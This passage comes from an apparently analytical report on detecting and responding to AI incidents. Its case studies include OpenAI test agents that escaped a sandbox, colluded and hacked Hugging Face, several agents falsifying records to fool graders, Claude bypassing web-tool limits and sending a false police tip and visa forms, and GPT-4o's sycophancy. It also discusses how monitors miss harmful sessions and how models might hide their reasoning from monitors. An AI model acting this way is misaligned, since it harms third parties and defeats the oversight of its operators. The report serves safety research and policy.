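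Some causes, such as cheating and a reluctance to give up, would have been visible in a single agent, but others required several agents. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could help the others, which a lone agent would have no reason to do. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time, but it would need more experiments to be confident.

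Agents also adopted each other's goals. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another posted "GO" and gave it six minutes to act. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack clearly unethical.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents acting as a collective posed an obvious risk. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation.

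### Unforeseeable or only unforeseen

OpenAI could have foreseen the general kind of failure, but not every flaw that the agents would exploit, because even the software's makers did not know about some of them. Hammond and colleagues had recommended testing whether groups of agents would collude or override safeguards. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had studied cheating by AI models for a decade. From late May, staff had seen agents writing to each other and using the internet without permission.

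OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that an earlier alert was technically possible, but weaker evidence about what the software would have caught in July, because OpenAI had since improved it using lessons from the incident. A day's warning would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and staff had let it continue after the alert on 27 June.

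After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked computer systems outside their task. It found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The reduction may give less protection when many agents are running than when only one is. Suppose 1% of agents would attack under test conditions and 0.01% would attack with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Among 10,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 100 to one, but the chance that at least one agent attacks is still 63%. If that agent shares a way in, others can use it, although they too would be less likely to attack.

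OpenAI had a reason to leave out some safeguards. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. This reason does not apply to monitoring, because software can read an agent's reasoning without interfering with its work, so OpenAI could have watched the same test much more closely.

### What each position can claim

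Defenders of advance controls can argue that one reliable barrier between the test and the internet would have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents were planning. OpenAI has since removed the shared download server from this research environment. But OpenAI had tested the original sandbox and believed it worked. The repairs in early July had the same weakness as a list of forbidden actions, because engineers blocked the routes they knew about and the agents found others.

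The case also supports using response as well as controls set in advance, because the agents' behavior revealed the problem weeks before they harmed anyone outside OpenAI. But OpenAI responded poorly. The team that noticed the messages in May did not get the warning to the right people, the staff on call in June let the test continue, and in July the company repaired the server without understanding what the agents had been doing there. Each time, OpenAI had the evidence and the power to stop the test. It has since begun writing clearer rules about who must act on such warnings.

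People who favour resilience can point out that Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own alert. Defences outside the AI developer therefore ended the attack, and they would have been just as useful against human hackers. But they did not prevent the intrusion, and Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences of a test it had not agreed to join.

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it, which is the most worrying part for those who fear that response comes too late. If the agents had tried to destroy data, they might have done so before anyone at OpenAI intervened. Some agents also falsified records of their actions, which could make it harder to trace the cause of a more serious incident. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all apparently small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive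 the grading software rather than people.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can join an attack within days, before a large AI company notices what its own systems are doing. It is not evidence that such failures are usually irreversible, since Hugging Face survived, investigators could study most of the agents' activity, and OpenAI changed how it runs its tests.

### Harm before release

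A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal prototype that caused most of the damage. METR had warned about this gap in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

METR argued that a powerful AI model, unlike an unsold car, can endanger the public before its release. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and its agents may pursue harmful goals while the developer is still training it. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, monitor their own use of models and tell the public more about the risks.

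Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI, made the same point after the break-in. He wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

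Response therefore has to begin when a developer first lets a model act, which may be during training. Earlier testing would help developers find dangerous behaviour sooner, but testing can itself be dangerous, as the agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Such tests need secure barriers, close monitoring and someone on duty with the authority to stop them.

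## Whether failures in use are noticed and corrected in time

A person with the authority to stop an AI system can use it only after noticing that something is wrong. The time between a failure and its repair has four parts:

1. Detection runs from the failure until someone responsible for the system notices it.
2. Containment runs from detection until the harm stops growing.
3. Notification runs from containment until the people affected know what happened.
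4. Lasting repair runs from notification until the same kind of failure is unlikely to happen again.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells 20 customers a day to take the wrong dose of a cough medicine. The staff notice after 30 days and take another two days to switch it off, so 640 customers get bad advice. Switching it off in one day instead of two would have spared 20 of them, but noticing after 15 days would have spared 300. If the pharmacy then takes ten days to contact the customers, some will keep taking the wrong dose even though the chatbot is off. If the pharmacy switches the chatbot back on without finding the cause, the chatbot will give the wrong dose again.

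Containment can also come before detection. A customer's doctor might correct the dose, and so contain the harm to that customer, before anyone at the pharmacy knows about the problem.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and every user had it by the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company missed the problem.

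The standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users whom OpenAI had given the update seemed to like it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and severe dangers such as biological weapons, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the good results, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

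The trial with real users was a poor check for this fault because many people enjoy flattery, and their approval doesn't show whether it harms them. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the update, but it would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to continue unless somebody had measured the right thing.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the fault. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This fits the definition of an emergent risk, but OpenAI did test the combined model before release, so a test for sycophancy might have found the problem. Many more people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and OpenAI had not made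 that use a priority.

OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company did not want to disrupt the service. The public statement came late on Tuesday, after widespread complaints from users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI therefore contained the problem and notified the public fairly quickly, but it had not announced the update itself, so people who noticed a change in ChatGPT had no explanation for it.

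Even a withdrawal this fast left many people exposed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a tenth of them talked to the updated model before it was withdrawn, and one in 100,000 of those acted on harmful advice, that would be 500 people.

It is harder to say when the problem was fixed. On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. These changes address the actual mistake, which was that nobody could stop the launch because of doubts. OpenAI withdrew one bad version in five days, but the underlying tendency lasted for months. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that chatbots were still flattering users in August.

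### A false police tip and 20 visa forms

Hundreds of millions of people could notice ChatGPT's flattery, but nobody was watching on 18 July 2026 when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

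According to the news agency report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, enter personal details or send anything destructive. A false tip does not clearly break any of these rules, which had the same weakness as the small firm's list of forbidden payments.

Anthropic did not discover until late September that its model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, puts the delay at more than two months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model submitted the tip, and most of that time passed before Anthropic found it.

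The tip site had contained the harm long before then by marking the message as spam and not passing it on to the police. A more convincing tip might have got through, and detectives could then have spent weeks on a false lead with no way of knowing that a machine had written it.

Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when reviewers found them, and Anthropic informed officials in early October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the forms were incomplete and that the agents sent them after practice environments failed to load. The failure would normally have just wasted a test, but it led to real applications because the agents had access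 to the real internet.

The single form in May did almost no damage, but if somebody had noticed it that month and traced the cause, Anthropic could have prevented the other 19. The harm from slow detection therefore includes later failures of the same kind as well as the damage from the first one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. The company describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and judged the real-world impact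 to be minimal. That judgement is reasonable for the cases described, but it covers only those Anthropic has found.

Anthropic then switched off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This contains the problem but does not fix it, because customers still want agents that can use the web. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it does not want to depend on such instructions, because users give agents vague tasks every day.

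An earlier case had taken even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

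Anthropic had kept the evidence for about seven months without knowing what was in it. Similarly, in the case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Keeping records helps an investigation, but it speeds up detection only if a person or program reads them in time.

### Why a good monitor gives mostly false alarms

No company can have people read everything its AI systems do, so it has to rely on software to pick out suspicious cases. Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Each day the monitor would flag 99 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

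In general, if a fraction *b* of sessions is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction *s* of the harmful sessions and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the fraction of alerts that are real is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When harmful sessions are rare, *b* is tiny and most alerts are false, even if *f* is small. If 10,000 of the 10 million sessions were harmful instead of 100, about half of the alerts would be real. A monitor of this kind is therefore least informative at the start of a problem, when a response would prevent the most harm.

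The false alarms also delay detection. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take about 840 hours, a full working day for 105 people. A team of 20 can read only 1,920 of them. If the alerts are in no particular order, the team will find about 19 of the 99 harmful sessions that day. The monitor will have flagged the rest immediately, but they will go into a growing backlog, not yet seen by anyone who could act on them.

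The team can therefore find more harmful sessions with a monitor that flags fewer of them. If the company raises the threshold so that the monitor catches only 80% of harmful sessions but wrongly flags 0.01% of the others, it gives about 1,080 alerts. The team can read them all and find 80 harmful sessions on the same day, instead of 19.

Another remedy is a second check of everything the monitor flags. If this check keeps 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 94 real and 200 false alerts remain, which three or four people could read in a day. But the second check must not make the same mistakes as the first. If both miss harmful conversations in Welsh, adding the second won't help catch them.

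After discovering the January break-in, Anthropic ran a much larger two-stage search. It first searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged records, which would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work at five minutes per record. The search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

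This is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of a search method. A search that caught only 47% of such break-ins would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The four cases were also similar, since all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The false police tip was discovered only after this search. Anthropic considers such actions much less severe than the break-ins, so the tip does not contradict the result, but a search for serious break-ins may miss less severe actions, such as submitting a web form that should not have been sent.

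Software can also act without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models that try to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. If the program recognises the attempt, all of this takes almost no time.

Whether a company can set a monitoring program to react to slight suspicions depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In a test, a false alarm only wastes a run, which the company can repeat. In a product with 10 million sessions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt about 10,000 innocent users daily. They might accept a short delay before an agent sends an email. They would be much less willing to accept one if the agent were managing a patient's oxygen supply, because stopping could itself be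 dangerous.

### What collections of incidents can show

To learn how organisations usually respond, researchers need more than a few well-documented cases. They use public collections of AI incidents, which consist mostly of cases that journalists have reported.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. For each entry, they had a language model extract from one news article what people had reportedly done about the failure. They could classify the responses in 6,893 entries.

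They found that an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, left out much of what happens after a failure, so they added four categories to it: correcting or restricting the system, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. These accounted for 37% of the responses in each of the first two collections and 42% in the OECD's. At least one of the four appeared in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the collection.

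These percentages include entries where the company promised a correction, a victim sued it, or it denied that anything had gone wrong, so they do not mean that organisations corrected four-fifths of the failures. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether anyone carried out a reported response or whether it worked. Their results are good evidence that plans for AI risk should cover lawsuits, restrictions and compensation, but not that response after release is effective.

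They treat denial separately from the other responses because it can make the harm last longer. For example, if a company insists that its hiring software is sound, other employers using the same software have less reason to check their own results. Denial may protect the company's reputation for a while, but it means the other employers take longer to detect the problem.

Counting incidents is also a poor way to tell whether a risk is growing. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the count depends on how often systems fail, how much people use them, and how likely a failure is to be reported. Suppose a collection lists 20 driverless-car incidents one year and 40 the next, while the distance driven rises from 10 million miles to 40 million. The reported rate has halved, from two per million miles to one. If journalists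 covered a quarter of the incidents in the first year and half in the second, the true rate has fallen further, from eight per million miles to two.

Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete reports of a disease. They correct the counts for late reports, for the amount of use and for swings in media attention. The aim is to place each kind of incident in one of six phases:

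1. Nobody has observed an incident yet.
2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents are increasing faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Incidents are common and steady, still without effective controls.
5. Incidents are common, but controls have made them less frequent or less severe.
6. Incidents are rare because controls work.

Different phases call for different action. A type of incident that is still rare may need only early-warning monitoring, while one that is spreading quickly may justify audits and mandatory reporting. Officials can often choose between these responses without an exact figure for the risk.

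Abraham and colleagues tested the method on driverless cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. They compared these official reports with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, which had led to 565 news reports. They concluded that statistical models of the press data could not determine the phase alone, but could help a panel of experts on the technology to do so.

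The average delay before a report in this group was 170 days. A collection with delays like this always undercounts incidents from recent months. If only half of all incidents are normally reported within three months, ten known incidents from the last quarter suggest that there were about 20. This correction works only if delays stay roughly the same, but a famous accident may prompt journalists to report the next one much faster.

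For most other uses of AI, there is no official count like miles driven. In a second case study, on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely the technology was used from the popularity of eight free software projects. This is a rough substitute, because it can count a criminal who makes thousands of fakes the same as a curious student who makes none.

Weak data can also seem more reliable as people repeat it. The AI Incident Database wrote in an informal blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian presented this in a headline as a study's finding.

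### The bias in press reports

Press reports miss minor failures and overrepresent dramatic ones, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The more serious problem for measuring response times is that journalists can report only failures that somebody has noticed. If companies found ten of 20 faults after an average of ten days, and the other ten were still hidden after a year, a collection of known incidents would give an average detection time of ten days.

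The collection is also biased in the other direction. When a company spots a fault within minutes and fixes it before anyone is hurt, newspapers have nothing to report, so the collection misses that success. Press reports could therefore make response after release look better or worse than it is, and nobody can tell which from the reports alone.

The police tip shows how much depends on what companies choose to disclose. It was in a spam folder, unknown to the police, and no journalist could have found it from public sources. It became public because Anthropic went through its own records and told the police. If a company had searched less carefully, the public would have known of fewer failures. Requiring companies to report incidents could reduce this problem, though they can report only what they have found.

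### Open-weight models

OpenAI was able to restore the old version of ChatGPT because the model ran on its own servers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said at the time, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it. If 10,000 companies run the faulty version and a third of those still using it switch each month, about 880 will still be using it after six months. Some of them may have adapted the model to their own work and be reluctant to repeat that effort with the corrected version.

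Open release makes each part of the response harder for the developer. The developer cannot see the conversations, so it has to learn about a fault from other people. It cannot switch the model off, and it may not know whom to warn. A lasting repair depends on thousands of organisations, some of which will never hear of the problem.

But open-weight models give their users some protection. The sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, whether or not they wanted it. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model gets an update only if it chooses to install one, and it can quickly return to the old version if the update is bad. Outside researchers can also study the model's parameters without the developer's permission. Open release therefore works best when users are competent and want the fault corrected, and worst when the fault is useful to them, as missing safeguards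 are to a criminal.

### Copied outputs and slow harms

Withdrawing a model leaves its earlier outputs in place. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Popchanovska and colleagues discuss, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The court penalised the lawyers and their firm. Correcting ChatGPT then would not have changed the brief, which was already in the court's files.

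Court cases invented by a model are fairly easy to catch, because a judge can look for them in the records of real cases. Errors in software can be harder to trace. If programmers have copied a model's flawed code into 400 programs, switching off the model will keep the flaw out of new programs, but somebody still has to find and repair each existing copy. The developer might be able to identify the programmers, but only if it has kept their conversations with the model, which many users would prefer it not to do.

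Some harms are spread too thinly to notice in a single conversation. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that about one in 1,300 involved what it calls reality distortion, such as false information the user believed, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. Such patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

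A person who read 1,000 conversations would expect to find fewer than one such case. If the rate rose to one in 1,000, they would expect to find one, and could not detect the change. In 1.5 million conversations, the same rise would take the number of cases from about 1,150 to 1,500, a difference too large to be chance. Only someone with access to a very large number of conversations can detect a harm this rare, and that is usually the developer.

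False alarms are a problem here too. If the software that classifies the conversations flagged one in 1,000 by mistake, it would add about 1,500 false cases to the 1,150 real ones. A change in its error rate might then look like a change in the harm, so researchers would have to check a sample by hand.

Correction is also only partial. A developer can train the next model to be more careful with the truth, but it cannot easily find everyone who came to believe something false a year ago, or change their minds. Some will have made decisions because of that belief, such as leaving a job or breaking with a friend. Early detection helps more with this kind of harm than any later remedy.

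### Defences outside the model

Supporters of resilience can reply that society often contains a failure before anyone knows its cause. The tip site discarded the false report without knowing that it came from an AI model, and Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about the attack. Similarly, an office that checks visa applications carefully will reject an incomplete one, whether a person or a machine sent it. With these defences, a developer's slow detection does much less harm.

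These defences work because the organisations already had to deal with bad input from people. Police who take tips online expect false ones, and any company on the internet expects intruders. It is less clear whether the defences would hold if the amount of bad input rose sharply. A clerk who can check 200 forms a day will manage with 20 false ones, but if agents send 2,000, honest applicants may wait for weeks. ChatGPT's flattery reached its users without passing through any clerk or filter.

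People who favour advance controls can reply, as they can about Hugging Face, that a reliably sealed test environment would have prevented the police tip, the visa forms and the four break-ins. But in the hacking tests, Anthropic had believed that the models were cut off from the internet, and someone had to find the mistake in the records before it could be corrected. A regular check that the barrier worked might have found it in a day.

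Another weakness of outside defences is that they can stop a failure without the developer hearing about it. The police site protected the detectives from a false lead, but the message stayed in its records for nearly three months, and no one told Anthropic that one of its models was making up evidence. If the site had been able to identify the sender and report the message, Anthropic could have started looking for the cause in July, before its agents sent 19 of the 20 visa forms.

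## How advance controls and incident response depend on each other

A message from the police site would have helped only if Anthropic had an address for such reports and somebody assigned to read them. Incident response depends on many preparations like these, which people have to make before they know what will go wrong. Advance controls also depend on response, because a failure often reveals which test or limit was missing.

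### What a response needs beforehand

Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI agent edit the program that sets its room prices. At 10:00 one of the agent's changes goes live, and the program starts charging 20 guests a minute the wrong price. A clerk notices at 10:25, after 500 guests have paid. If the chain saved the previous version and the engineer on duty is allowed to restore it, the repair takes five minutes and the total reaches 600 guests. Without a saved version, engineers need three hours to rebuild the program, and the total reaches 4,100.

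Restoring an earlier version, known as rollback, can fail even when somebody has kept a copy. If the agent's change also converted the booking records to a new format, the old program may be unable to read them. The chain could keep the records in both formats for a week, but it would have to decide this before the change went live. Rollback also doesn't refund the 600 guests. The chain needs a log of what each guest paid and should have paid to do that.

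The chain could also try each change at one of its 20 hotels first, so that a faulty change would make only about one guest a minute pay the wrong price. The clerk might take longer to notice so few wrong bills, but even if that took three hours and the repair took five minutes, only about 185 guests would be affected.

Monitoring reduces risk only if it triggers timely action, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so whoever notices a problem needs someone to call. Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand which parts of a system they can isolate without breaking the rest, and what harm doing nothing would cause. Saul thinks teams that respond well do so because they "did the governance work when it was boring", not because they are faster.

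### The ten practices of October 2026

After a summer in which agents from several companies escaped from tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on preparing for such events. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls AI "super intelligence", which is now the US government's preferred term.

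| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and build technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
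| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Preparation includes familiar advance controls. Developers should give agents only the access they need, let them contact only approved network addresses where possible, and run them on computers that exist for a single task, so that one agent cannot leave notes for the next. Developers should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in these controls.

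Much of the preparation, though, is for when a barrier fails. The agencies want developers to build ways to stop agents quickly and to write a policy for responding to particular situations, with software to enforce it. Staff should agree how to score an incident's severity, practise with drills, and have a channel for outsiders to report problems.

The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because their agents produce too much data for people to read. A practical compromise is to have software read everything and people check a sample, including some sessions the software marked harmless, because otherwise nobody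 will learn what it misses.

OpenAI's handling of its agents before the Hugging Face break-in shows why the later practices matter. Engineers rebuilt the server without keeping its messages, so they lost evidence that might have changed their next decision. Saving a copy first, and attacking the rebuilt server themselves before resuming the tests, would have taken a few days at most and might have prevented the break-in.

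The agencies also want executives, once informed of the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes more sense for restarting than for pausing, because an agent can keep doing damage while staff try to reach an executive, whereas a delay in restarting usually costs only money. A company could therefore let the staff on duty stop a test and require an executive's approval to restart it.

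### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures that limit the agents' task or keep people in charge of the agents. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

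If an agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and leaves it alone, the discovery is probably a near miss. Using the password to read other agents' files is a control incident, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The NSA (2026) press release gives a narrower description, in which the agents' actions have "real-world impacts". A company that used that description might not count the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May, although they were the earliest warning of what happened in July.

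"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. When a fraudster's email gets a payments agent to send money to the wrong account, the guidance treats the action as instructed. The firm still has a security incident, but the fraudster caused it, and the remedy may differ.

The definition also leaves out some emergent risks. The two hospital agents that halted surgery followed their operators' instructions and broke no limit. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 broke no limit either. A company that searched only for control incidents could miss both, so it also needs to watch outcomes, such as the number of operations or the effects of a chatbot's advice on its users.

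Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does tell developers to accept reports from outsiders and coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, and nearly all its advice is for the organisation that runs the agents. It gives a company in Hugging Face's position no right to a warning, to the attacker's logs or to compensation.

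It is often unclear who should warn whom. If a shop's agent, built on a developer's model, breaks into a supplier's computers, the developer may have the records while only the shop knows what the agent was supposed to do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

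### From a hazard to its requirements

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have methods for planning prevention and response together. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply three of these methods to an imagined AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They based the company on public documents from real developers.

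One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, works backwards from an unacceptable loss:

1. The analysts name the loss. Here, people lose control of the company's software or infrastructure.
2. They describe a hazard, a state of the system that could lead to the loss. For example, the safeguards may no longer match the abilities or independence of the model in use.
3. They reverse the hazard to get a requirement for prevention. The safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times.
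4. They add a requirement in case prevention fails. The company must detect the mismatch, then remedy it by strengthening the safeguards or restricting the model to what the existing ones can handle.
5. They look for ways in which an action, or its absence, could leave the system in the hazardous state. For example, staff may shut down an agent only after it has done harm.

The same steps would work for the hospital. The loss is that patients die because surgery has stopped, and the hazard is that fewer than ten urgent operations a day can go ahead. To prevent this, the hospital could forbid the ordering agent to buy less than 40 units of blood a day. To detect it, software could alert a manager whenever the next day's list has fewer than ten operations. The hospital could then suspend both agents and go back to last month's schedule, provided someone had saved a copy.

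This approach suits emergent risks because analysts need less foresight to detect a hazard than to prevent it. The minimum order prevents only a shortage that starts with the ordering agent. The alert works whether operations fall because of the agents, a strike or a broken lift. But someone must still recognise beforehand that too few operations would be dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that different analysts could reasonably produce different lists of hazards.

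A shutdown can come too late even if every part works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues give two general causes. The responder may recognise the danger but have to wait too long for the company's approval procedure, or the warning may be held in a queue before it reaches the responder. Better tests of the model would not fix either problem.

They found a related problem in the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI had described publicly. That monitoring reviewed an agent's work only after a session ended, so a company might put the agent's code into use before the monitor's warning arrived. The hotel chain could avoid this by holding every price change until its monitor had finished. If the monitor took 25 minutes and caught the fault, no guest would pay the wrong price and the chain would have nothing to roll back, but urgent repairs would also take 25 minutes longer.

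Another method checks whether a plan assigns each task to someone. The published safety frameworks mention the authority to pause or restrict a model, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named holder of that authority. They did find a named holder of the authority to expand a model's use before an audit. The companies may have given someone the authority to pause or restrict a model without saying so, but outsiders cannot check this, and staff need to know who that person is in an emergency.

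### Deciding in advance when to stop

People find it easier to agree on a reason for stopping before they have a product to defend. Suppose a developer gives a few clinics a program that writes up doctors' appointments, having decided beforehand to withdraw it if more than three of the first 1,000 notes contain a wrong dose. If the true rate is one in 1,000, which the clinics consider acceptable, the chance of a needless withdrawal is only 2%. If the true rate is eight in 1,000, the chance that the developer will withdraw the program is 96%.

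If the developer had not set in advance the number of dosing errors that would stop the trial, somebody could have argued after the fourth error that one of the doses was nearly right and should not count. But the rule only covers faults that somebody is counting. If every dose were correct but the program sometimes put a note in the wrong patient's file, the trial would continue.

OpenAI adopted a broader rule after the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run or test. OpenAI says this requirement applies to the most severe alerts. It has also clarified when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond,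 and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The rule does not require anyone to have predicted what the agents would do. It also changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the staff on call saw agents misusing the server and let the test continue. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have had to show that it was false before continuing, which they could not have done because the agents had taken control of the server.

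Up to an hour can still pass between detection and a pause. That would probably have been fast enough in July, because OpenAI's later monitoring could have given a day's warning, but it may be too slow for other attacks. OpenAI ultimately wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

The hour also starts only when the monitor detects something. OpenAI's monitor relies on models' written reasoning, and Fortune cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says the company designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. If models learned to hide them anyway, the rule would offer little protection.

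Pausing by default costs money. Suppose a company gets ten severe alerts a month, nine of them false, and its staff can dismiss six of the false ones within half an hour. The company then pauses four times, and the three needless pauses, at $200,000 each, cost it $600,000 a month. That is worth paying if the real alert concerns an attack on another company. The larger danger is that tired staff will start dismissing alerts to avoid the expense. The company can discourage this by having people from another team recheck some of the dismissed alerts.

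### How incidents change the next design

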